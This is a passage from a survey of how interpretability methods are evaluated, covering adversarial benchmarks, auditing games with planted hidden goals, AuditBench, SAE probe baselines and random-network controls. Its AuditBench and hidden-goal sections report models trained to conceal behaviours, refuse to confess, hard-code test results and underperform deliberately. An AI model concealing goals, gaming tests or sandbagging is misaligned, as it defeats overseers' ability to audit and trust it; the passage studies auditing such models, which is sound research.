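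*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a public website where researchers could run it on other tasks. It started with natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Its main measure was how often people could fool a model. Kiela and colleagues argued that a system's worst case is more informative than its average, because the worst case is what matters when people rely on the system for something critical.

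### Tests built around one model's mistakes

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that a team can top an adversarial test merely by building a model that differs from the one the question writers were trying to fool. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a large pool of questions correctly, but make unrelated mistakes. If the organisers build a test from the first model's mistakes, the first model will score 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally good. A team could even do this on purpose, for instance by avoiding the data that the other model was trained on.

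The scores in *Adversarial NLI* support this. When Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same two ordinary datasets, RoBERTa scored about 4 points higher on an ordinary test. On round 1, where the writers tried to fool BERT, RoBERTa led by 48 points. On rounds 2 and 3, where the writers tried to fool RoBERTa, it trailed BERT by 4 and 7 points. The models' ranking therefore depended on which one the writers had attacked. The two models shared some weaknesses, since BERT also scored below chance on the rounds aimed at RoBERTa. Dynabench's fourth round of the task targeted two models with different architectures, which should reduce the problem but won't remove it.

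Bowman and Dahl also point out that an adversarial test leaves out whatever the target model already does well, so a new model could lose one of those skills without losing points. They suggest keeping an ordinary benchmark for routine use and holding occasional competitions where people attack several systems separately, so that organisers can compare how hard each one is to fool.

### Do more rounds produce better models?

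Supporters of the loop also hoped that models would learn from the cases that fooled them. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning crowdworkers to three groups. One group wrote questions about Wikipedia passages in the normal way, while the other two wrote questions to fool a model, either BERT or ELECTRA. Workers in those two groups received 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

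Training on questions that had fooled BERT helped with other adversarial tests. With this training, RoBERTa got 21.9% of answers exactly right on a test designed to fool it, compared with 12.8% after training on the same number of normal questions. But on nine of 12 datasets from other sources, BERT did significantly better when trained on normal questions instead, and by more than 10 points on six of them. The bonus probably distorted what workers asked about. Only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 in the comparable normal set, perhaps because workers noticed that BERT was good at dates.

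That experiment had only one round. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds of natural language inference on ten passages. It compared hypotheses written without a model to fool, hypotheses written to fool a fixed model, and hypotheses written to fool a model retrained after every round. Each method produced 550 hypotheses per round. Researchers then wrote a separate test without trying to fool any model.

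Normal data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but by round 20 the model trained on data from the full loop had reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on normal data. People scored 93.2%. The new examples helped ALBERT, a different model, by less. It reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% on normal data. Wallace and colleagues found that the adversarial examples contained fewer wording cues and more varied sentences. However, each one cost about twice as much, and none of the three methods improved accuracy on tests about other passages. The twenty rounds seem to have covered the ten passages more thoroughly without teaching the model much about inference in general.

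Both experiments used adversarial cases as training data. Most interpretability methods don't learn from old benchmark cases, so they would benefit only if their designers studied the failures and fixed the methods. The distortion that Kaushik and colleagues found is more relevant to interpretability, because it affects any test whose writers are paid to find failures.

### Why progress can stall after three rounds

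Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied an idealised version of the loop. In each round, model builders produce a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on the current data. Annotators then find all its mistakes, and the organisers mix these with the earlier data in equal parts. The final prediction for any input is the majority vote of the classifiers from every round.

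Three rounds help a great deal. Suppose ε is 1% and the original data represent the cases people care about:

- The first classifier is wrong on at most 1% of cases.
- The second trains on data that is half original and half the first classifier's mistakes. An error of 1% overall allows at most 2% on either half, so the first two are wrong together on at most 1% × 2% = 0.02% of cases.
- The third trains on three equal parts, so it can be wrong on at most 3% of each. It shares at most 1% × 3% = 0.03% of cases with the first classifier's mistakes and 2% × 3% = 0.06% with the second's.

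The majority is wrong only when at least two classifiers are wrong, which happens on at most 0.11% of cases, or 11ε².

Further rounds may not help, because each old batch of mistakes becomes a smaller part of the mixture. With 100 equal parts, a classifier can fail completely on one of them and still have an error of 1%. Shirali and colleagues proved that the loop cannot guarantee an error below ε²/8, whatever the number of rounds or the weights in the mixture. They also describe a design that runs the loop three times and combines the results, which reduces the error to the order of ε³ but needs nine rounds of annotation.

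These are worst-case results, so a particular benchmark may do better. But when Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop on a set of images and a set of sentence pairs, the error levelled off above zero, even though a perfect classifier existed. The theory is compatible with Wallace and colleagues' gains over 20 rounds. It assumes that annotators find every mistake in each round, whereas Wallace and colleagues collected only a few hundred examples at a time, so their 20 rounds may correspond to far fewer in the theory.

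Wrong labels cause a worse problem. Suppose 4% of yes-or-no questions are labeled at random, and a model gets 99% of the others right. It will appear to fail on half of the randomly labeled questions, or 2% of all questions, and will actually fail on just under 1%. About two-thirds of the failures collected for the next version of the benchmark will therefore be noise. Shirali and colleagues proved a general version of this result.

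In round 1 of *Adversarial NLI*, 29.7% of all hypotheses seemed to fool the model, but the share fell to 18.3% after other people checked the labels. More than a third of the apparent failures did not hold up, and in rounds 2 and 3 about half did not. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent mistakes may be mistakes by the people writing the examples, and a benchmark without reliable checking would reward systems for matching the writers' wrong labels.

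### What became of Dynabench

Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) presented the platform as a radical change in how people evaluate AI. The company later passed it to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its hardware benchmarks, which reported more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 new examples. Dynabench also came to host more conventional contests. BabyLM, a 2023 contest for language models trained on small amounts of text, required entrants to submit through Dynabench but ranked them on a fixed set of existing and held-out tasks.

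Dynabench has survived, but it did not replace static benchmarks. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* lists a sustainable source of funding among the goals of Dynabench's current managers. A benchmark of this kind needs writers, checkers and new models for as long as it runs, while a static one needs them only once. This continuing need would probably be a serious obstacle in interpretability if people had to write every case, because the field is much smaller than language processing and the BlackboxNLP shared task attracted only a few teams.

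### Searching for inputs that break a circuit

In language processing, people try to fool the model, but in interpretability they would try to defeat an explanation of the model or the method that produced it. They could look for inputs on which the explanation fails, or change the network that needs explaining.

Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tried the first approach in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). They took three published circuits for predicting indirect objects, completing a year with a later one, and filling in the documentation of a Python function. They replaced everything outside each circuit and searched for the inputs where the circuit's predictions differed most from the full model's. The circuits for indirect objects and Python documentation failed to match the full model on some ordinary examples of their tasks. Miller and colleagues had already found poor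 matches on individual sentences, but searching for the worst cases shows how poor the match can get.

This kind of test takes less human work than the one in *Adversarial NLI* because nobody has to check labels. The full model's output is by definition the correct answer, so a computer can search thousands of inputs. People still have to decide whether an input belongs to the task. If a circuit for indirect objects fails on a sentence with four names, the researchers who found it can fairly reply that they never claimed it would work there. A model may also use different circuits for different prompt templates, in which case new prompts change the mechanism being explained.

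Bowman and Dahl's objection applies here too. If the organisers collect sentences that break last year's best circuit, they will favour any new circuit that fails on different sentences. But searching for such sentences takes little compute, which makes the competition Bowman and Dahl suggest practical. The organisers could run a separate search against each circuit, with the same number of inputs, and compare the worst 1% of results. They would have to compare circuits of the same size, since a circuit that includes nearly the whole model is almost impossible to break.

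A circuit that survives such a search is more credible than one that only does well on average. But like any faithfulness score, the search compares only outputs, so it can't verify an explanation of how the circuit arrives at them.

### Planting flaws for people to find

The other approach restores the answer key by having someone deliberately put a flaw in a network for researchers to find. In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained 12 *trojans* into image classifiers. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when the image contains a trigger, such as a small patch, a visual style or an everyday object. They then tested whether interpretability tools helped people identify the triggers.

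Many of the tools did badly. Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods for making saliency maps, and the maps often failed to highlight the trigger even when the image contained it. Other tools generate new images to show what a network responds to, and these did not need an example of the trigger. In a 2024 competition on the same benchmark, new tools of this second kind set a record, but Casper and colleagues concluded that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still hard.

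In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in its training would favour, and to hide this goal. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included SAEs, ordinary prompting and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The exercise showed that auditing can work, but the successful teams had several kinds of access at once, so we can't tell how much the interpretability tools contributed. The same people also couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

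### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by having an AI agent investigate and by creating many more models for it to investigate. They put each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, in four ways, which makes 56 models. The behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

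Two of the choices concern how the model acquires the behaviour. Some models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 normal ones. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a model behaved that way. In an automatic test on 50 scenarios, every model showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did.

Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess. At first, models trained on documents confessed to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The researchers collected confessions and had another model rewrite them to remove the revealing parts. They trained half of the models only to imitate the rewritten answers, and the other half also to avoid the original confessions, using a method called KTO. The second approach was more effective, reducing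 confessions to about 2% for models trained on documents and 1% for those trained on conversations.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it also had one other tool. At the end it listed up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each target in each of 13 set-ups, so every overall figure below comes from 896 investigations.

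| Additional tool | What the investigator receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversations with the target | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The target's continuations of many plain texts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | Messages that the target writes in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Replies that the target has to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
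| The same three without a helper | The same, but the investigator has to write each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Reports from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Replies after shifting the target's activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes a varied set of prompts. It made a very large difference, mainly because the investigator used the tools poorly without it. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could have used text completion, it never did.

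None of the three best tools uses the target's internals. Five other tools do, including SAEs, steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. These five raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on targets that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on targets trained with KTO. No tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group of targets, which had learned from conversations and then been trained with KTO.

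The positive result warrants some caution, partly because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in the published averages. None of the 12 was trained with KTO, and six are among the 14 models in the group where the internal tools helped most. Some of that advantage may come from tuning the tools to those models, though KTO could also have made the behaviours harder to detect. Text completion with a helper succeeded on 86.6% of runs with document-trained models after the weaker training and 82.6% after KTO.

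### How the loop would work with planted behaviours

AuditBench is adversarial but not yet dynamic. Its 56 models and 14 behaviours are public, so a future investigator agent may know the possible behaviours before it starts. Haklay and colleagues found this problem with published circuits. It would be worse here, because an agent with ten guesses could do well by naming common behaviours from the list. The organisers could measure this effect by letting the agent guess without access to the target model. Planting new behaviours would help more, and is much easier than discovering a new circuit because language models can write most of the training data.

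The organisers would have to be careful about which models they add. If they kept only those that had defeated the best investigators, they would also collect models in which the behaviour is too weak to notice or the official description is too narrow. *Adversarial NLI* would have filled up with wrong labels in the same way. One behaviour in AuditBench is becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Investigators who saw clear evidence of this sometimes called it sycophancy, which the scoring counts as a miss. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that Llama had quirks of its own before they trained it, and an investigator that discovers one of these gets no credit, even though it is correct about the model.

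Difficulty depends on the training method as well as the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one training method could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets. New rounds should therefore vary the training method. They should also keep the old targets, so that a tool can't gain by getting worse at what earlier tools did well. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow training like theirs may leave obvious traces inside a model. A harmful tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training might be harder for the same tools to find.

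### Finding a behaviour without understanding it

An investigator can identify a planted behaviour without learning how the network produces it. In AuditBench, the most successful investigators never looked inside the model. They prompted it in unusual ways until its answers revealed something about the behaviour. This is useful for safety, but a high score doesn't measure understanding of mechanisms.

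AuditBench lets researchers test whether a particular tool helped, because the same agent investigates the same targets with and without it. One model was trained to be sceptical about AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with conversation alone, and in eight of 16 when it also had SAE features. Those features concerned regulation and the governance of AI, so the agent could see what to ask about. This is good evidence that the SAE helped. But the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with activation oracles, 15 with text completion, and 15 with prefilling with a helper. Looking inside the model was therefore not necessary, since text completion and prefilling don't require it.

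Even when an SAE helps, it may only give the agent a topic to ask about. The agent learned that the model's activations had something to do with regulation, then asked questions until it saw the bias. It did not have to find where the bias arises or which components turn a question about a law into a sceptical answer. If the researchers had mislabelled half of the SAE's features, the agent could still have succeeded, as long as the labels included one useful word.

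A failure is just as hard to interpret. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE found clearly relevant features about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The low score was therefore partly due to the agent. A more capable one might use the same features well, which could change the ranking of tools even if the tools stayed the same.

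The choice of behaviours also matters, because an interpretability tool adds little when conversation is enough to find the behaviour. Flattery, for example, appears in almost every reply. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which people using only prompts could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Behaviours like that would test interpretability tools more fairly. The organisers could select them by first confirming that the model has each behaviour, then discarding any that a good investigator finds through conversation alone.

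This would show that a tool provides information that prompts don't, but not that anyone has the right explanation. The organisers of an audit know what they trained the model to do, but not which circuit it learned for doing it. To reward explanations for identifying the correct mechanism, they would need to plant the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

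## What do tuned baselines and mandatory ablations reveal about interpretability methods?

In AuditBench, the investigating agent did worse with some tools than with conversation alone, which nobody would have noticed without a baseline. Researchers elsewhere in machine learning have long asked for such comparisons, with baselines tuned as carefully as the new method. They also want method ablations, which remove one part of the new method to see whether it causes the gain.

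### Where the gains come from

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that many papers fail to identify the source of their gains. Authors often change several things at once and credit the most interesting change, even though the improvement may come from tuning.

In the same year, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom used an automatic search to tune language models built on the LSTM, a neural network design from 1997, as thoroughly as newer designs. With this tuning, the LSTM outperformed the newer designs on standard word-prediction benchmarks. Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim found something similar in 2020 for metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Papers had often reported more than double the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier, but when Musgrave and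 colleagues ran old and new methods under the same conditions, the improvement was marginal at best.

Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed in *Show Your Work* (2019) that authors report the best score they would expect after one try at choosing the settings, after two tries, and so on. Suppose a new method scores 60, 70 or 80 depending on its settings, with equal probability, while an older method always scores 72. With one random try, the new method scores 70 on average, which is worse than the older method. With two, its expected best score is 74.4, which is better. In one of the paper's examples, logistic regression beat a neural network at judging the sentiment of sentences for budgets of up to ten tries but lost with larger budgets, a change that a table of each method's best score would not show.

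### Ablating the method rather than the network

Interpretability researchers also use "ablation" to mean replacing activations, which tests a part of the network. A method ablation tests a part of the researchers' own procedure without changing the network.

MIB's results include enough variants of EAP to serve as an ablation of EAP-IG, its best circuit discovery method. EAP-IG makes two changes to the crudest variant. It takes replacement values from a second input rather than an average, and it averages the gradient over several steps. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, Mueller and colleagues report a CMD (where lower is better) of 0.29 for the crudest variant. The first change reduces it to 0.03, and the second makes no further difference. In Qwen, the first change reduces it only from 0.18 to 0.15, and the second reduces it to 0.02. Testing only one of these models would therefore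 have led someone to credit the wrong change for the improvement in the other. The benefit of the first change should also be discounted somewhat, because MIB scores circuits using the same kind of replacement values.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

SAEs have been compared with baselines more often than most interpretability methods have, and many of these comparisons involve probing. If an SAE splits activations into separate concepts, a probe that reads only the few relevant features should be less affected by irrelevant ones.

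Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence implies another. The main experiment had four steps:

1. They ran Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, on each text and stored the activations at the last token.
2. For the SAE probe, they passed these activations through an SAE and kept the 16 or 128 features that differed most, on average, between "yes" and "no" examples. They then trained a logistic regression on those features.
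3. For the baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and tried ten settings for each.
4. They picked whichever classifier did best on validation data and recorded its test score. They did this once with only the baselines to choose from, and once with the SAE probes added.

The last step measures what SAEs add for someone who already has the ordinary tools. An SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They didn't help when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, they also did no better when the researchers randomly flipped some training labels.

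SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, meaning it had a 99% chance of ranking a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase. It had apparently learned the English words rather than the idea of a living room.

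Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat their baseline. Their SAE probe used the highest activation of each feature anywhere in the text. For the baseline, they took the highest value of each number in the activation vector, which works poorly because individual numbers in the vector usually have no clear meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to read, and the SAE's advantage shrank:

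| What the SAE probe reads | What the baseline reads | Datasets where the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of the two | 8.7% |

The paper says this comparison used 60 datasets, but no whole number of wins out of 60 gives these percentages. The percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the winner changed on only a few datasets. The pattern is still convincing because it kept recurring. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline, even though they wanted SAEs to win.

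### Google DeepMind's negative results

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, describes a similar test at Google DeepMind with a more practical goal. The probes had to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The data also contained harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for a harmful sentence in capital letters. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

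An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used only one SAE feature could not even fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 SAE features fitted the training data and worked on similar examples, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The SAE probe could have done worse because 20 features are too few or because the SAE discards useful information. To test this, Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations. This probe also did significantly worse on the new data than a probe on the original activations. So the SAE had discarded information that mattered for this task, and a better choice of features could not have recovered it.

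The team decided to put less work into improving SAEs and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. It based this on probing results, on other groups' disappointing results on steering and on removing dangerous knowledge, and on the fact that most of the successes involved rather contrived tasks. The team kept SAEs for jobs such as debugging and planned to study models trained to be deceptive, models that reason at length, and the differences between versions of a model. Nine months later it announced the wider turn to proxy tasks.

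### Steering and swapping variables

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, so that its text expresses some concept. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared SAE steering with several alternatives on two Gemma models. A language model judged whether each answer expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE steering did much worse than both. For detecting a concept, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

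The concepts in *AxBench* came from published descriptions of SAE features, so an SAE could fail because its feature was bad for steering or because the description was wrong. Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that many features that respond to a concept in the input do little to produce it in the output. Steering worked two to three times better when they selected features by their effect on the output, which made SAEs competitive with supervised methods. The original comparison had tested SAEs with a poor way of choosing features, which shows that new methods, like baselines, can be badly tuned.

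MIB's comparison of SAE features with plain neurons is cleaner in this respect. It used the same algorithm and supervision to learn which coordinates to swap, so only the coordinates differed. For the answer to an easy science question, neurons averaged 82% in Gemma and 85% in Llama, compared with 70% and 74% for SAE features. On RAVEL, neurons led by only 1 to 4 points. Mueller and colleagues note that they didn't tune any of the baselines exhaustively.

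They also included a cruder baseline, which swaps the entire activation vector. In the best layer, this transferred the answer to the science question 100% of the time in both models, so no other method could beat it. A perfect score on this variable doesn't show that a method has isolated the answer, because swapping the whole vector might carry everything else along with it. The baseline did worse when the variable was the position of the correct choice. In Gemma, its best layer reached 74%, compared with 88% for DAS, so DAS had probably separated something that the whole vector mixes together.

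### Random networks and random circuits

Some methods and metrics fail to beat a random control, which ought to be easy. MIB includes randomly chosen circuits as a reference point for its scores. Information flow routes is a method that keeps a connection when one component's output closely resembles the next component's input. On arithmetic in Llama, its circuits had a CMD of 0.22, compared with 0.75 for random circuits (lower is better). On indirect objects in the same model, its circuits scored 0.83, worse than the 0.74 of random circuits. A reader who saw only the 0.83 would know that the result was poor, but not that it was worse than chance.

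In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about the same on interpretability as features from trained models. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to "Tuesday". The description "the word Tuesday" will then correctly predict when the feature is active, but the feature reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommended measuring how abstract features are and routinely comparing results with those from random networks.

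### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- *Frozen decoder:* the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
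- *Frozen encoder:* the SAE learns its directions and activation thresholds, but the encoder's weights stay random.
- *Soft-frozen decoder:* both parts learn, but each direction has to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point.

These are method ablations, since each restricts one part of SAE training. Korznikov and colleagues judged them in four ways. They measured reconstruction, which is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. To test interpretability, they had one language model describe a feature and another use the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. For sparse probing, they classified texts using the single best feature. For causal editing, they tried, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

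The headline comparison is close. The best restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. But the last two restricted scores come from different SAEs, as the results for one SAE design in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Reconstruction | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
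| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted SAE matched the ordinary one on everything. Ordinary SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, across two designs and three model layers with three training runs each. Their lead was larger when a probe could use five features instead of one. In a later layer of Gemma, they scored 0.90 with five features, while the best restricted SAEs for the two designs scored 0.83 and 0.86.

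The causal editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the others alone. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it would always fail on the first measure and succeed on the second. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama, even ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a restricted SAE that matches them there scores little better than making no edit.

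The soft-frozen decoder did match on causal editing in the middle layer, but it is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within 37 degrees of any particular concept. But a direction can be useful without pointing straight at a concept. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity typically about 0.02 in magnitude. Moving a direction 37 degrees towards a concept raises its similarity to that concept to about 0.6. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal, and its success may show mainly that training doesn't have to move the directions far.

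The frozen encoder is the stricter control for probing, because random weights determine which texts each feature responds to. It still scored 0.64, compared with 0.5 expected from guessing. With 73,728 features to choose from, a few will fit almost any concept by luck. A score of 0.65 from a new SAE would therefore mean very little, even though it is well above guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new SAE design and comparing them on each metric separately. This is practical for small SAEs, since each SAE in their study took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. They present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than of SAEs themselves, which is fair. In a separate experiment on artificial data, they also found that SAEs could reconstruct the data well without finding the true features.

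### A general test against random networks

Random controls can also provide a statistical test for many interpretability methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance.

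The proposed test has three steps. Researchers first apply their method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. They then randomise the network's weights B times and repeat the whole analysis each time. Finally, they calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks does as well as the trained one, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual 5% threshold.

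In the first of three demonstrations, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in random networks. The probes averaged the activations over each review, so even a random network probably preserved enough information about individual words, such as "terrible", to make the task possible.

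In the second, probes predicted parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, because the test measures only what the trained layers add. Much of the information is already present in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and survives a pass through random layers.

The third concerned the claim that language models contain a map of the world. A probe could predict the coordinates of places from the embeddings of Pythia-160M with an R² of about 0.45. When the researchers kept the embeddings but randomised the layers above them, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. With the trained layers, it rose slightly above the embeddings' score and was clearly higher than the random version's in the final layers. The trained layers therefore contributed something, but most of the apparent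 map was already in the embeddings.

As the last example shows, researchers have to decide what to randomise. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered, while randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers contributed. Researchers could also shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network, and each baseline may give a different answer.

The paper claims that randomising all the weights leaves no dead-salmon results. That is too strong, since a test at the 5% level still allows up to one false alarm in 20. Testing several layers also requires more random networks. BERT has 12 layers, and the simplest correction for testing them all divides the 5% threshold by 12. Passing that threshold takes at least 239 random networks, however well a layer does, so the part-of-speech results, which used 100, would not pass.

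### Why a winning explanation can still be wrong

A method that beats random networks has found something that depends on training, but its explanation may still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network that copies an input of 0 or 1 to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Researchers who set B to zero will find that A alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and those who set A to zero will find the same for B. Both circuits are faithful but incomplete, and preferring the smaller one doesn't help because they are the same size.

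A different experiment does help. If researchers set the input to 0 and force A to 1, the network outputs 1, which the explanation based on B alone fails to predict. The right experiment is easy to find here because both routes are visible. In a large network, researchers may not know that a second route exists, and a stronger baseline would not reveal it.

An accurate explanation can also score worse than a baseline. Suppose a model's concept of a harmful request differs slightly from the one people used to label the data. A linear probe can learn the human definition from the labels. An SAE that had recovered the model's concept perfectly would do worse on the test, even though its feature would be more informative about how the model works. A commenter on Google DeepMind's results raised this possibility and suggested testing whether SAE features predict what the model does next, such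 as whether it refuses.

### What counts as equal effort

Kantamneni and colleagues call for equal effort on baselines, though equal effort is hard to define for such different methods. They tried ten settings for each baseline, but an SAE probe also depends on the SAE's size, how many features are active at once and how many the probe may use. An SAE takes far more computing power to train than a logistic regression, although many people can share a trained one.

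They worked in layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have hurt the SAEs. They also narrowed down the SAEs partly by their average test scores, which should have helped the SAEs. These choices favour opposite sides, so they probably don't explain the result.

Dodge and colleagues' curves would make such comparisons more transparent, but they count how many settings were tried, and the decisive improvement in the probing study was a new idea, a probe that learns which tokens to read. No search over the settings of a last-token probe would have produced it. A budget can't easily account for the time researchers spend thinking about a competing method. One practical solution is to invite people who believe in the baseline to tune it, as happens with an open leaderboard.

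### The case for SAEs as discovery tools

Defenders of SAEs object that probing tests the wrong thing. Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't need anyone to name the concept first, so it can turn up something unexpected. For example, Smith and colleagues used their SAE to discover that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before the main comparison, and acknowledge that doing so slightly favoured the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned the formatting instead of the harm.

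In the discussion of these results, Samuel Marks, who had led the hidden-goal audit, argued that even a perfect SAE might not make probes generalise better. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers that rely on a few concepts generalise well, which is a claim about classification rather than SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse results would have been acceptable, but a large gap implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection is convincing for the probes that use only 20 features, but it doesn't explain why a probe on the full reconstruction also did worse.

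Marks would prefer to test whether people can use SAE features to control what a classifier relies on. Marks and colleagues had earlier studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, partly by using gender. They read descriptions of its SAE features and removed the features related to gender, without needing data labelled by gender. But a simple baseline, deleting gendered words from the biographies, later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that this made the task less impressive, but maintained that interpretability could still help where such shortcuts don't exist. Searching the training data by meaning had also been a good baseline in the hidden-goal audit.

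Discovery therefore needs baselines too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to discover that AI-written texts in one dataset were more likely to end in a full stop than human ones. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most to punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, an SAE feature led them to wrong labels, which logistic regression could also find. However, on sentences where the majority vote of three language models contradicted the label, the single SAE feature was right considerably more often than logistic regression.

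In both cases, the researchers looked for a simpler method after they had already used the SAE to learn what to find. A fairer test would give different groups of people the same unfamiliar dataset and count how many real flaws each group finds in the same time. Some groups would use an SAE, and others would use clustering or a language model that reads the examples.

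## Does reporting variance make interpretability comparisons trustworthy?

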